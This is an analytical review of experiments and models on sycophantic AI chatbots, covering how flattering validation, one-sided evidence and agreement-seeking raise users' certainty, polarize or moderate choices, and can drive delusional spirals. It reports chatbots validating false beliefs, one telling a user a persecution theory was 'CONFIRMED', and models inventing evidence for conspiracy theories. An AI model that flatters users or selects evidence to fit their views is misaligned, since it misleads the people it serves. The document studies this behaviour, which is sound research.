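Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, included more comparisons. They ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants, whom they recruited so that Democrats and Republicans were fairly balanced. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the four groups in the first experiment, which used GPT-4o and the subject of gun control:

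- a standard chatbot, with no special instructions
- a chatbot told to validate the participant's view
- a chatbot told to question that view and open the participant up to others
- a control chatbot that talked about owning cats and dogs

The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, people preferred validating chatbots to questioning ones and chose to interact with the validating ones. Brief conversations with validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased.

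These preferences are again between agreement and opposition, so they do not show that people would choose a validating chatbot over a standard one. *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, a news summary from Particle.news, reports that chatbots told to validate people made them more extreme and certain than standard chatbots did. If so, the special instructions caused part of the harm found in these experiments, and ordinary conversations would do less harm. But the summary is weak support for the comparison, because it also says that the questioning chatbots did not make attitudes less extreme, which contradicts the researchers' abstract.

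The third experiment dropped the standard chatbot and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to separate the effects of validation and one-sided facts. Some versions gave facts on one side of the issue, and others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for the effect on extremity and certainty, while the validation accounted for people's enjoyment. A chatbot could therefore please Ben by telling him that his worries about immigration are understandable, but to make his opinion much more extreme, it would have to give him reasons. Training on enjoyment alone would directly favour only the validation, although the two may be hard to separate in practice, since a chatbot that calls Ben's worries well founded will often go on to say why.

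### An accuracy-first chatbot against the default

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with three versions given added instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, point out flaws in the user's reasoning, hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument, and remain respectful. The "soft" sycophant was told to be supportive and disagree very gently, and the "hard" one was told to agree even at the expense of the facts.

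Naveed and Fain first tested the versions without human participants. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions by arguing for a wrong answer. In another, they described the same dispute to the model twice, once from each side.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both sides of the same dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
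| Accuracy-first | 82% | 20% | 19% |
| Default | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Soft sycophant | 45% | 59% | 41% |
| Hard sycophant | 9% | 72% | 63% |

All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary test questions that did not include a user's opinion, so unequal knowledge did not cause the differences between them.

In the main experiment, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the accuracy-first version lowest. On five-point scales, after adjustment for other differences, it scored 0.78 points below the default for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. It also scored significantly below both sycophants for respect and satisfaction.

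Neither sycophant scored significantly better than the default on any of these measures, even though the hard sycophant was far more agreeable in the tests. The default already averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a small gain.

These results suggest that the reward for agreement levels off. The default model got better ratings than one that often disagreed, but agreeing more than the default did not improve ratings further. Training on such ratings would then make a model that often disagrees more like the default, but would do little to make the default more like the hard sycophant. The experiment also found no sign that such training would make the default less agreeable.

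Engagement, measured by the number of messages, showed a different pattern from approval. Participants exchanged about as many messages with the accuracy-first version (3.6 per discussion) as with the default (3.4) or the hard sycophant (3.3), and the differences were not significant. However, participants were completing a paid task, so the number of messages is weak evidence of whether they would have returned the next day.

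It is also unclear what the participants disliked about the accuracy-first version. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed its tone as well as how often it agreed. Its low score for respect may mean that it came across as cold, despite the instruction to be respectful. Or participants may have disliked being made to doubt themselves. Their confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default, although they changed their opinion about equally often with both.

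In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote two complaint emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. A language model graded the final emails and found their quality similar across the versions. People who used the accuracy-first version added 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default. These results offer little evidence that blunter feedback helps, but the emails were fairly easy to write, and a harder task might show a larger difference.

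### Agreement is pleasant

The simplest explanation for the better ratings is that people enjoy hearing that they are right. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues supports this, because enjoyment depended on validation rather than facts. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report similar evidence about personal support from five studies with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks. Sycophantic AI provided emotional support and immediately boosted people's self-esteem, but talking to other people came to seem harder by comparison.

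Participants in the experiments trusted the agreeable chatbots more and considered them less biased, so pleasure doesn't fully explain why users reward agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that people often called the agreeable chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". They seem to have taken its agreement as a sign that it was good at its job, so asking users to rate accuracy instead may not solve the problem.

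### Agreement as a sign of quality

Someone who cares only about the truth can reasonably trust a source more when it agrees with them, as Gentzkow and Shapiro showed for news. A poor source makes more mistakes, so it will contradict a well-founded belief more often than a good source will.

Take the earlier example, in which Anna is 80% sure that immigration makes the country richer and thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). A good chatbot can agree with her in two ways. Either she is right and so is the chatbot, or both are wrong:

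Chance that a good chatbot agrees: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A useless chatbot agrees half the time, whatever the truth. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the chatbot is good becomes:

If it agrees: (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.37 / 0.62 ≈ 60%

If it disagrees: (0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.13 / 0.38 ≈ 34%

Disagreement lowers the chance that the chatbot is good by 16 percentage points, and agreement raises it by 10. The effect grows with Anna's confidence. If she were 99% sure, agreement would raise the chance to 64%, and disagreement would lower it to 18%. If she had no opinion, she could learn nothing about the chatbot's quality from its answer.

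Repetition makes the effect much stronger. Suppose the chatbot agrees with Anna on five unrelated questions, and she was 80% sure of her view on each. She should now think there is an 88% chance that the chatbot is good. If it gives Ben the opposite answers, and he was 80% sure of those, he should reach the same conclusion. A chatbot that panders can therefore earn a reputation for accuracy with both of them.

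A chatbot can suit each user without anyone seeing what it told the others, but a news company needs separate products to suit different audiences. This is because a newspaper prints the same article for everyone. Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of CNN, whose domestic channel kept an American flag on screen after the attacks of September 11, while its international channel soon dropped it.

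The reasoning also depends on Anna considering only good and useless chatbots, not a flatterer that agrees with everybody. Suppose she thinks all three are equally likely. If the chatbot agrees with her, the chance that it is good stays at about 33%, while the chance that it is a flatterer rises to 45%. If it disagrees, she can rule out the flatterer, and the chance that it is good rises slightly, to 34%. If Anna takes the possibility of flattery seriously, then, she has no reason to reward agreement. The participants who called the endorsing chatbot "objective" evidently did not suspect it of flattery.

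### Telling the two explanations apart

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper in which people found studies of the death penalty more convincing when the results supported their own views. Psychologists often treat this as a sign that people like to have their beliefs confirmed, but a reader who only wanted good evidence could react the same way. Both explanations also fit differences in trust in the media. In a survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives but fewer than 15% of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, and the pattern was reversed for National Public Radio.

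The explanations make different predictions about what happens when people can check the answer. If users reward agreement because they take it as a sign of quality, most of the reward should disappear once they learn the truth, because they no longer have to guess how good the source is. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and much more in reports on a distant war or the effects of a tax. They note that local sports columnists do not excessively favour their home teams when predicting results, which readers can check within days. If users instead reward agreement because it is pleasant, some of the reward should remain even after they learn that the chatbot was wrong.

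None of the chatbot experiments made this comparison. They used personal conflicts and political opinions, where answers are hardest to check. A test could give participants factual questions, let a chatbot agree or disagree with their guesses, and reveal the answers to a random half of participants before anyone rates the chatbot.

### Higher ratings for arguing for a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, collected ratings from people who had no firm opinion for a chatbot to confirm. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who put its likelihood between 25% and 75% could take part. A model whose instructions allowed it to invent evidence then argued for or against the theory.

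The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and had 1,092 participants. Their average belief in the theory started at 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The second experiment, with 814 participants and the standard GPT-4o, had similar results.

Participants liked the model better when it argued for the theory. In the first experiment, they gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.14 when it argued against. They also rated its arguments higher (4.11 out of 5 instead of 3.84) and found it more collaborative. The differences were about the same size in the second experiment. Yet the model was much less accurate when it promoted the theories. In the second experiment, 23% of its main claims for them were false, compared with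 4.5% of its claims against them.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument cannot explain much of this. By their argument, someone who thinks a theory is 55% likely to be true should raise their estimate that a source is good only from 50% to 52% when the source agrees with them. Costello and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so arguing against one challenged their judgment. Arguments for a conspiracy theory may also be more surprising than arguments against it. This second explanation fits the ratings well, since the clearest difference was in how much new information people felt they had received.

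Participants rated the model about equally unbiased whichever side it took, but people in the political experiments considered chatbots that opposed them highly biased. The most likely reason is that the participants who discussed a conspiracy theory had not yet taken a side, although the topics and instructions also differed. If so, whether people see a chatbot as biased depends on whether it contradicts a belief they already hold, but a chatbot can earn higher ratings for misleading content even when they have no such belief.

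All participants who had heard the case for a theory later had a second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims. In both experiments, this lowered their belief to below its starting level. But they had rated the first model before the correction, just as someone using a chatbot at home may press the thumbs-up button long before learning that an answer was wrong.

The model's instructions greatly affected how persuasive the false theories were. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, promoting a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11 points. In an experiment with newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 followed the instruction and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Developers can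 evidently train a model to resist such requests, though the higher ratings for the misleading version would give them no incentive to do so.

### Ratings from people who use Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at ratings that people had given in ordinary use. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, studied conversations with the company's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment potential, which includes agreement but is broader. When a conversation risked distorting someone's beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, such as telling a user that their theory of being persecuted was "CONFIRMED". Claude rarely made up the claims itself.

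In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. To study approval, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the sample as a whole.

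This is the only one of these studies to use real approval signals, but it provides the weakest evidence of what caused them. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who ask Claude about a relationship may give more generous ratings than those who ask it to fix a program. The researchers say the pattern was consistent across topics, which makes that explanation less likely. However, they could not tell how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, so a user may have approved of something other than the validation.

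Ratings differed between users who seemed to have noticed a problem and those who had not. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later told it they regretted doing so, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Conversations that showed this kind of harm received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs received more than average, and most of these users expressed no regret. This is what we would expect from Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument, since the first group had learned how the advice turned out and the second had not. But regret is also unpleasant, so the difference in ratings fits the other explanation too.

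Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model also favored disempowering answers, as users apparently did. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among the answers. Selecting for higher scores did not much change the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model neither favored them nor reliably steered Claude away from them.

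## A rule-discovery experiment and two models of how agreement raises confidence

When a chatbot tells Ben he is right about immigration, he learns nothing new about it, so it is not obvious why he should become surer of his view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on vanity or wishful thinking. A chatbot that agrees with people also tends to give them examples that fit what they said. If people assume those examples are a fair sample of the world, they can reasonably become more confident, even though they have learned nothing about whether they are right.

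### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In Wason's version, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule they follow by proposing other sets of three. Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and try sets that fit, such as 8-10-12. Each set obeys the rule, so the guess seems more and more likely to be right. But Wason's rule was only that the numbers increase, and people who never try a set like 1-2-3 cannot find that out.

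Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had GPT-5.1 supply the examples. Their 557 participants started with 2-4-6, guessed the rule in writing, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. They guessed and rated again after each of two new sequences from the chatbot. For each of four versions of the chatbot, the table shows how it chose the sequences, how many participants ended with the right rule, and how participants' confidence changed between the first and last guess.

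| Version | New sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Fitted the person's guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Disconfirming | Broke the person's guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random | Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. About 16% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group, but the random group would still have done best even if everyone who gave no rating had failed. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and disconfirming versions could be due to chance.

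Random sequences mostly produced doubt. Seven in ten people who saw them still missed the rule, but they lost confidence in their guesses. If the people who found the rule had kept their confidence, the others would have had to lose about 81 points on average to account for the overall drop, so many of those who found it probably had doubts too.

The disconfirming version may have helped less because it ruled out one guess at a time. A random sequence might not go up at all, but 2-8-14 still goes up in equal steps even though it doesn't go up by two, so a participant could replace one narrow guess with another.

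A fifth version had instructions to praise people's thinking but none on how to choose sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the default. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the flattery. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that one-sided facts, rather than validation, made political attitudes more extreme.

The experiment cannot show why the default chatbot chose confirming examples. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on users' ratings may have taught it to agree. But it may also have treated a user's guess as a request for examples that fit it, or continued the pattern in the conversation.

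### Why selected examples are convincing

Suppose a participant considers only two rules, "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers", and thinks they are equally likely. She assumes that the chatbot picks at random from all the sequences the true rule allows. Using even numbers up to 20, and allowing repeats, 8 sequences fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one. The chance of seeing 8-10-12 is therefore 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1000 under the broad one. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the narrow rule becomes:

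(0.5 × 1/8) / (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 × 1/1000) = 0.0625 / 0.063 ≈ 99%

Her reasoning is sound, given her assumption. If any even numbers were allowed, such a neat sequence would be a remarkable coincidence. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 to match her guess, it would have chosen it under either rule, so the sequence isn't evidence for her guess and her confidence should still be 50%.

In Batista and Griffiths's general model, an unbiased chatbot draws examples from the world, while a sycophantic one draws them from whatever hypothesis the user has just stated. They prove that sycophantic examples leave the average belief in a population unchanged. Imagine 100 people who each give the narrow rule a 70% chance and the broad rule a 30% chance. Suppose they state rules in those proportions, so 70 name the narrow rule and 30 the broad one. If each person sticks to that rule and the chatbot keeps supplying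 examples drawn from it, the 70 will become nearly certain of the narrow rule and the 30 of the broad one. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 70%, but hardly anyone is unsure. With examples from the world, all 100 would have moved towards the true rule.

The participants' confidence rose much less than this reasoning would justify. They may have considered many more rules, or doubted that the sequences were random. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the predicted effect but provides little evidence about its size in other settings.

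### A simulated conversation about vaccines

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled much longer conversations. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. In their model, a user is unsure about a single claim, such as whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. Each round has four steps:

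1. The user voices an opinion. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 60% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines.
3. The chatbot reports one thing. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two headlines, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply gives whichever report would most support the opinion she voiced, true or false.
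4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Suppose Anna begins at 50%. A reassuring headline has a 60% chance of appearing if vaccines are safe and a 40% chance if they are dangerous, and an alarming headline has the reverse. Today there is one of each: a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. Anna says she has doubts about the flu shot. An impartial reply is equally likely to mention either headline. A sycophantic one mentions the allergic reaction, or falsely claims that the study did find a link. Either way, her belief that vaccines are dangerous becomes:

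(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%

Anna is now more likely to voice doubt in the next round. If she does and gets another sycophantic reply, she reaches 69%. She passes 99% once she has received twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones. If she had begun by saying she trusted vaccines, the same process would have pushed her toward the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each share of sycophantic replies they tested. They counted how many users ever became at least 99% sure of the false claim. The model's numbers imply that fewer than 1% do with an impartial chatbot. The share was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached half when all of them were. When every reply is sycophantic, the evidence has no influence, and Anna's early remarks largely decide which claim she comes to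 believe. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with 50 rounds and found that 44.5% of users reached that level of certainty when four replies in five were sycophantic.

At every sycophancy rate, fewer users became certain of the falsehood when the chatbot made up reports at random than when it matched them to the user's opinion, so false reports alone do not explain these results.

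The rate for real chatbots is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70%, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues with medical and mathematical questions. But Batista and Griffiths report that models in those tests changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot picks the evidence that best supports a user's opinion.

### A truthful chatbot and a suspicious user

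Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, they forbade the chatbot to say anything false, so it could only choose between the two real headlines. This made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it, and even a sycophancy rate of 10% had a significant effect.

In the model, vaccines are safe, so both headlines are reassuring on 36% of days. On the other 64%, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can report something alarming to a user who voices doubt, whereas an impartial one would do so on only 40% of all days. Even if every reply is sycophantic, alarming reports outnumber reassuring ones only when the user is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot is therefore much more dangerous to someone who already has strong doubts than to someone who is undecided.

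The other remedy was to warn users that the chatbot may be sycophantic. These informed users do not know how often it is, so they try to work out both its sycophancy rate and the truth from its replies. Far fewer of them became certain of the falsehood. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, notes that the scale on the chart for informed users ends at 1.5%, compared with 60% for trusting users. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, informed users' risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates it fell, because users noticed that the replies kept matching their own remarks and stopped relying on them. Their confidence then stayed near 50%, so they moved toward neither the falsehood nor the truth.

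With both remedies combined, the risk was still significantly above that level when the sycophancy rate was 20% or more. Informed users were also more vulnerable to the truthful chatbot than to the lying one, probably because flattery is harder to recognize when it consists of selected true reports.

Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we should expect real people to be vulnerable too, but this does not necessarily follow. The trusting user in the model calculates perfectly but starts with a false belief about the chatbot, so a stubborn or distrustful person who calculates badly might be safer. But suspicion does not always protect people. Torres's delusion continued even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

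### What the result depends on

Anna hears about vaccines only from the chatbot. Suppose she also read headlines chosen at random. Once she always voices doubt, a lying chatbot that is always sycophantic gives her an alarming report every round, and she would need about five headlines per round to cancel its effect. With a truthful chatbot, she would need only about 1.4. Outside sources could therefore protect many people from a truthful chatbot, provided they trust those sources as much as they trust the chatbot.

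Other models also suggest that outside evidence matters. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) describe a threshold below which a user's own scepticism outweighs the chatbot's agreement. Above it, a false belief can sustain itself, though strong and genuine outside evidence can still reverse it. In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), the same researchers object that earlier models leave out other people. They add a social network in which a few well-connected people learn the truth and draw the rest away from the falsehood. Because those few never give in to anyone else's opinion, the model shows only that outside influence could work.

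What a user comes to believe can also affect other people. In Konigsberg's simulation, users talked to a second person after using the chatbot. Informed users almost never became certain of the falsehood, yet they passed on 85% to 95% as much bias as trusting users did. However, Konigsberg measured bias as how much less the second person learned than they would have from someone who had used an impartial chatbot. An informed user whose confidence is still at 50% has little to teach anyone, so much of this bias may be missing knowledge rather than a false belief.

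The result also depends on repetition. Even three sycophantic replies in a row would leave Anna only 77% sure that vaccines are dangerous. To become surer, she has to keep returning to the subject, and her growing doubt about vaccines has to keep shaping the replies. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found signs of such a loop in the chat logs of people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the influence came mainly from the person. The chatbot's influence on the person also lasted longer than the person's influence on the chatbot. But these people had already become deluded, so we cannot tell from the logs how often ordinary conversations develop this way.

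Finally, the chatbot has to select evidence that fits the user's view, and the user has to believe that the selection is fair. Ordinary chatbots may not consistently select evidence this way, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents evidence meant to ease worries that sycophantic AI confirms what users already believe.

### How a belief about a social group would fit

Neither Batista and Griffiths nor Chandra and colleagues studied prejudice. Batista and Griffiths say it is unknown whether their result extends to political and social beliefs. People may hold such beliefs more firmly than a guess about numbers, but chatbots may be less willing to contradict those beliefs, because developers train chatbots to avoid giving offence.

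A belief about a group would fit Chandra and colleagues' model with little change. Suppose Ben wrongly suspects that immigrants commit more crime than people born in the country. He mentions this, and the chatbot tells him about a burglary by an immigrant. He takes this for a typical news report and becomes more suspicious, which makes him more likely to raise the subject in the same way again. With the same 60% and 40% as in the vaccine example, if Ben starts out 80% sure, he would need only eight more reports for his view than against it to pass 99%, compared with Anna's twelve.

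Forbidding the chatbot to lie would probably protect Ben less than it protected Anna. For convenience, Chandra and colleagues gave the chatbot only two pieces of evidence to choose from. With ten, at least one would support Ben's suspicion more than 99% of the time, and a chatbot that can search the web has thousands. Every large group includes some criminals, so the chatbot could always cite real ones.

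These examples would mislead Ben in the same way that 8-10-12 misleads people about the rule. A burglary by an immigrant fits the idea that immigrants are especially prone to crime, but it fits equally well with the idea that some people in every group commit crimes. To find out which idea is right, Ben would have to compare crime rates among immigrants and everyone else, which he cannot do from a list of true stories about immigrants.

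This process would strengthen a real prejudice only if Ben revealed his suspicion and returned to it often, relied on few other sources, and believed that the chatbot's examples were typical. The chatbot would also have to supply supporting stories instead of citing crime rates or objecting, which is far from certain. In the audit by Bisbee and colleagues, ChatGPT and Grok still mostly gave the right-wing populist a clear "no" on illegal voting.

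Prejudice also involves more than a mistaken estimate. Both models describe how sure someone is of a factual claim, but Ben could learn the correct crime rates and still dislike immigrants as much as before.

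## An experiment in which a flattering adviser moderated people's choices

A chatbot can agree warmly with someone and still mention the other side, although the models of rising confidence assume that a sycophantic reply contains only what supports the user's view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University tested how talking to such a chatbot affects people's choices. The conversations brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together.

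In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from an earlier economics study instead of choosing tasks likely to show an effect. Participants might split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, estimate a tax bill, or decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most tasks involved real money.

For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger little or a substantial amount. Some then decided immediately. Others first talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, stating their leaning in their opening message. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide".

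To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments for or against the choices and had Claude Sonnet 4 identify which came up in each conversation. Its judgments matched those of human raters 79% of the time, slightly more often than the raters matched each other.

The researchers measured polarization as the gap, in standard deviations, between the average final choices of people who had leaned one way and those who had leaned the other. They also measured the gap between the two groups' confidence that the right choice lay on a particular side.

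| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments supporting the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap in final choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gap in confidence | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it narrowed the gap between the two groups' choices by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chat, so the extra sycophancy pushed choices apart only enough to cancel the moderating effect.

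The more sycophantic chatbot significantly widened the gap in confidence, so people became surer that they had been leaning the right way, even though their choices were no more extreme.

The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the effect. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and someone who already leans towards one cannot choose anything more extreme, so any change of mind narrows the gap. When the researchers used participants' confidence instead of their choices for these tasks, and adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the estimate was 0.13, still clearly different from zero.

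The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the only task with even borderline evidence of a wider gap, people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. In tasks involving moral concerns, the gap narrowed by just 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no significant difference between moral tasks and the rest, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the chatbot moderates moral choices.

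### What experts had predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the experiment's results. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to polarize people's choices, and only 10% predicted a moderating effect at least as large as the one the experiment found.

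Nearly three-quarters of the experts who expected the chatbot to moderate people's choices thought that more sycophancy would moderate them more, perhaps because people would see through the flattery and reconsider. In the experiment, more sycophancy moderated choices less. Only six of the 249 experts predicted both that the chatbot would moderate choices and that sycophancy would weaken this effect.

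### Why agreeable advice could bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. In the experiment, it gave roughly three arguments for a person's leaning for every two against. If someone had already thought of the arguments for their leaning but not those against it, only the opposing arguments were new to them. The researchers add that a little agreement may make people more willing to listen, and that people may discount praise from a chatbot as they discount an advertisement.

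Two conversations reproduced in the paper show how the chatbots differed. In this task, three people could each put up to $3 into a shared fund, which was then multiplied by 1.2 and split equally. Both participants were leaning towards contributing little. The ordinary chatbot pointed out that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the person who gave it, but that the group as a whole would gain. When the participant asked what it would do, it suggested a moderate contribution, and the participant gave $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot told the other participant to trust their instincts, and that participant gave nothing.

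The best evidence for the explanation comes from the seven tasks with a correct answer. The ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors in these by 0.12 standard deviations, so it must have told them something useful. People's choices converged less in tasks where a larger share of the chatbot's arguments supported the user, and this share predicted convergence better than how flattering the chatbot was.

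The researchers also considered whether extra time to think explained the moderation. But conversations with both chatbots took about three minutes, and only the ordinary one clearly moderated choices. Random error could also draw choices towards the middle, but it would not have made answers more accurate.

The evidence is weaker for tasks without a correct answer. The researchers point out that the ordinary chatbot made people more certain of their decisions, which suggests they found it informative. However, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more in these tasks, by 0.19 standard deviations compared with 0.12, so reassurance can evidently make people more certain too.

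Choices can also converge because everyone gets the same advice, whether or not it is good. If a chatbot recommends a moderate contribution to everybody, generous and cautious people will both move towards it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent that leaned towards one of two defensible options at each of several steps. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, but the specialists went along with it 86% of the time. Two specialists whose agents had the same random leanings would usually have agreed, even though neither had learned which option was better.

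### Whether companies or users would push for more flattery

A moderating effect would be less reassuring if chatbots were becoming more sycophantic. To check whether they were, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All the models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none matched its more sycophantic one. Models released since 2024 showed no significant upward trend in sycophancy. Even if the small rise in the data were real, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot.

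This comparison used only each model's first reply to a short message about an everyday decision. It did not include the memory features or long conversations that made some models more agreeable in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although that difference could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more. Participants rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again.

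These results fit Naveed and Fain's finding that the reward for agreement levels off. Cheng and colleagues found a clear preference for agreement only when the alternative was disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so they cannot say whether users would accept less agreement than they now get.

Participants could say whether they would rather use a chat on the current task or save it for a later one. They wanted it more for complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less for moral ones. The researchers found no sign that they preferred it for tasks where it polarized choices. Regular use of AI did not seem to make people more vulnerable to polarization either. The gap narrowed by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest.

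### How far the result extends

Participants had usually formed their leanings a minute or so before the chat. Someone who has just read the rules of a game about a shared fund has few reasons for their first impression and little to lose by changing it. Ben may have held his view of immigration for decades and heard most of the arguments on both sides, and his friends may share it. The two opposing arguments that were new to the participant in the earlier example might not be new to him.

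Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity or self-image, and cite the experiments on politics and personal conflicts as signs of this. But they also report that standard chatbots, unlike those told to validate or challenge people, had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. A standard chatbot may therefore neither moderate political views, as it did the economic choices, nor make them more extreme.

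The experiment also cannot rule out the spiral that Chandra and colleagues modelled, because each participant discussed a task only once. But nearly four in ten of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and the spiral would be much less likely with a chatbot that regularly mentions the other side.

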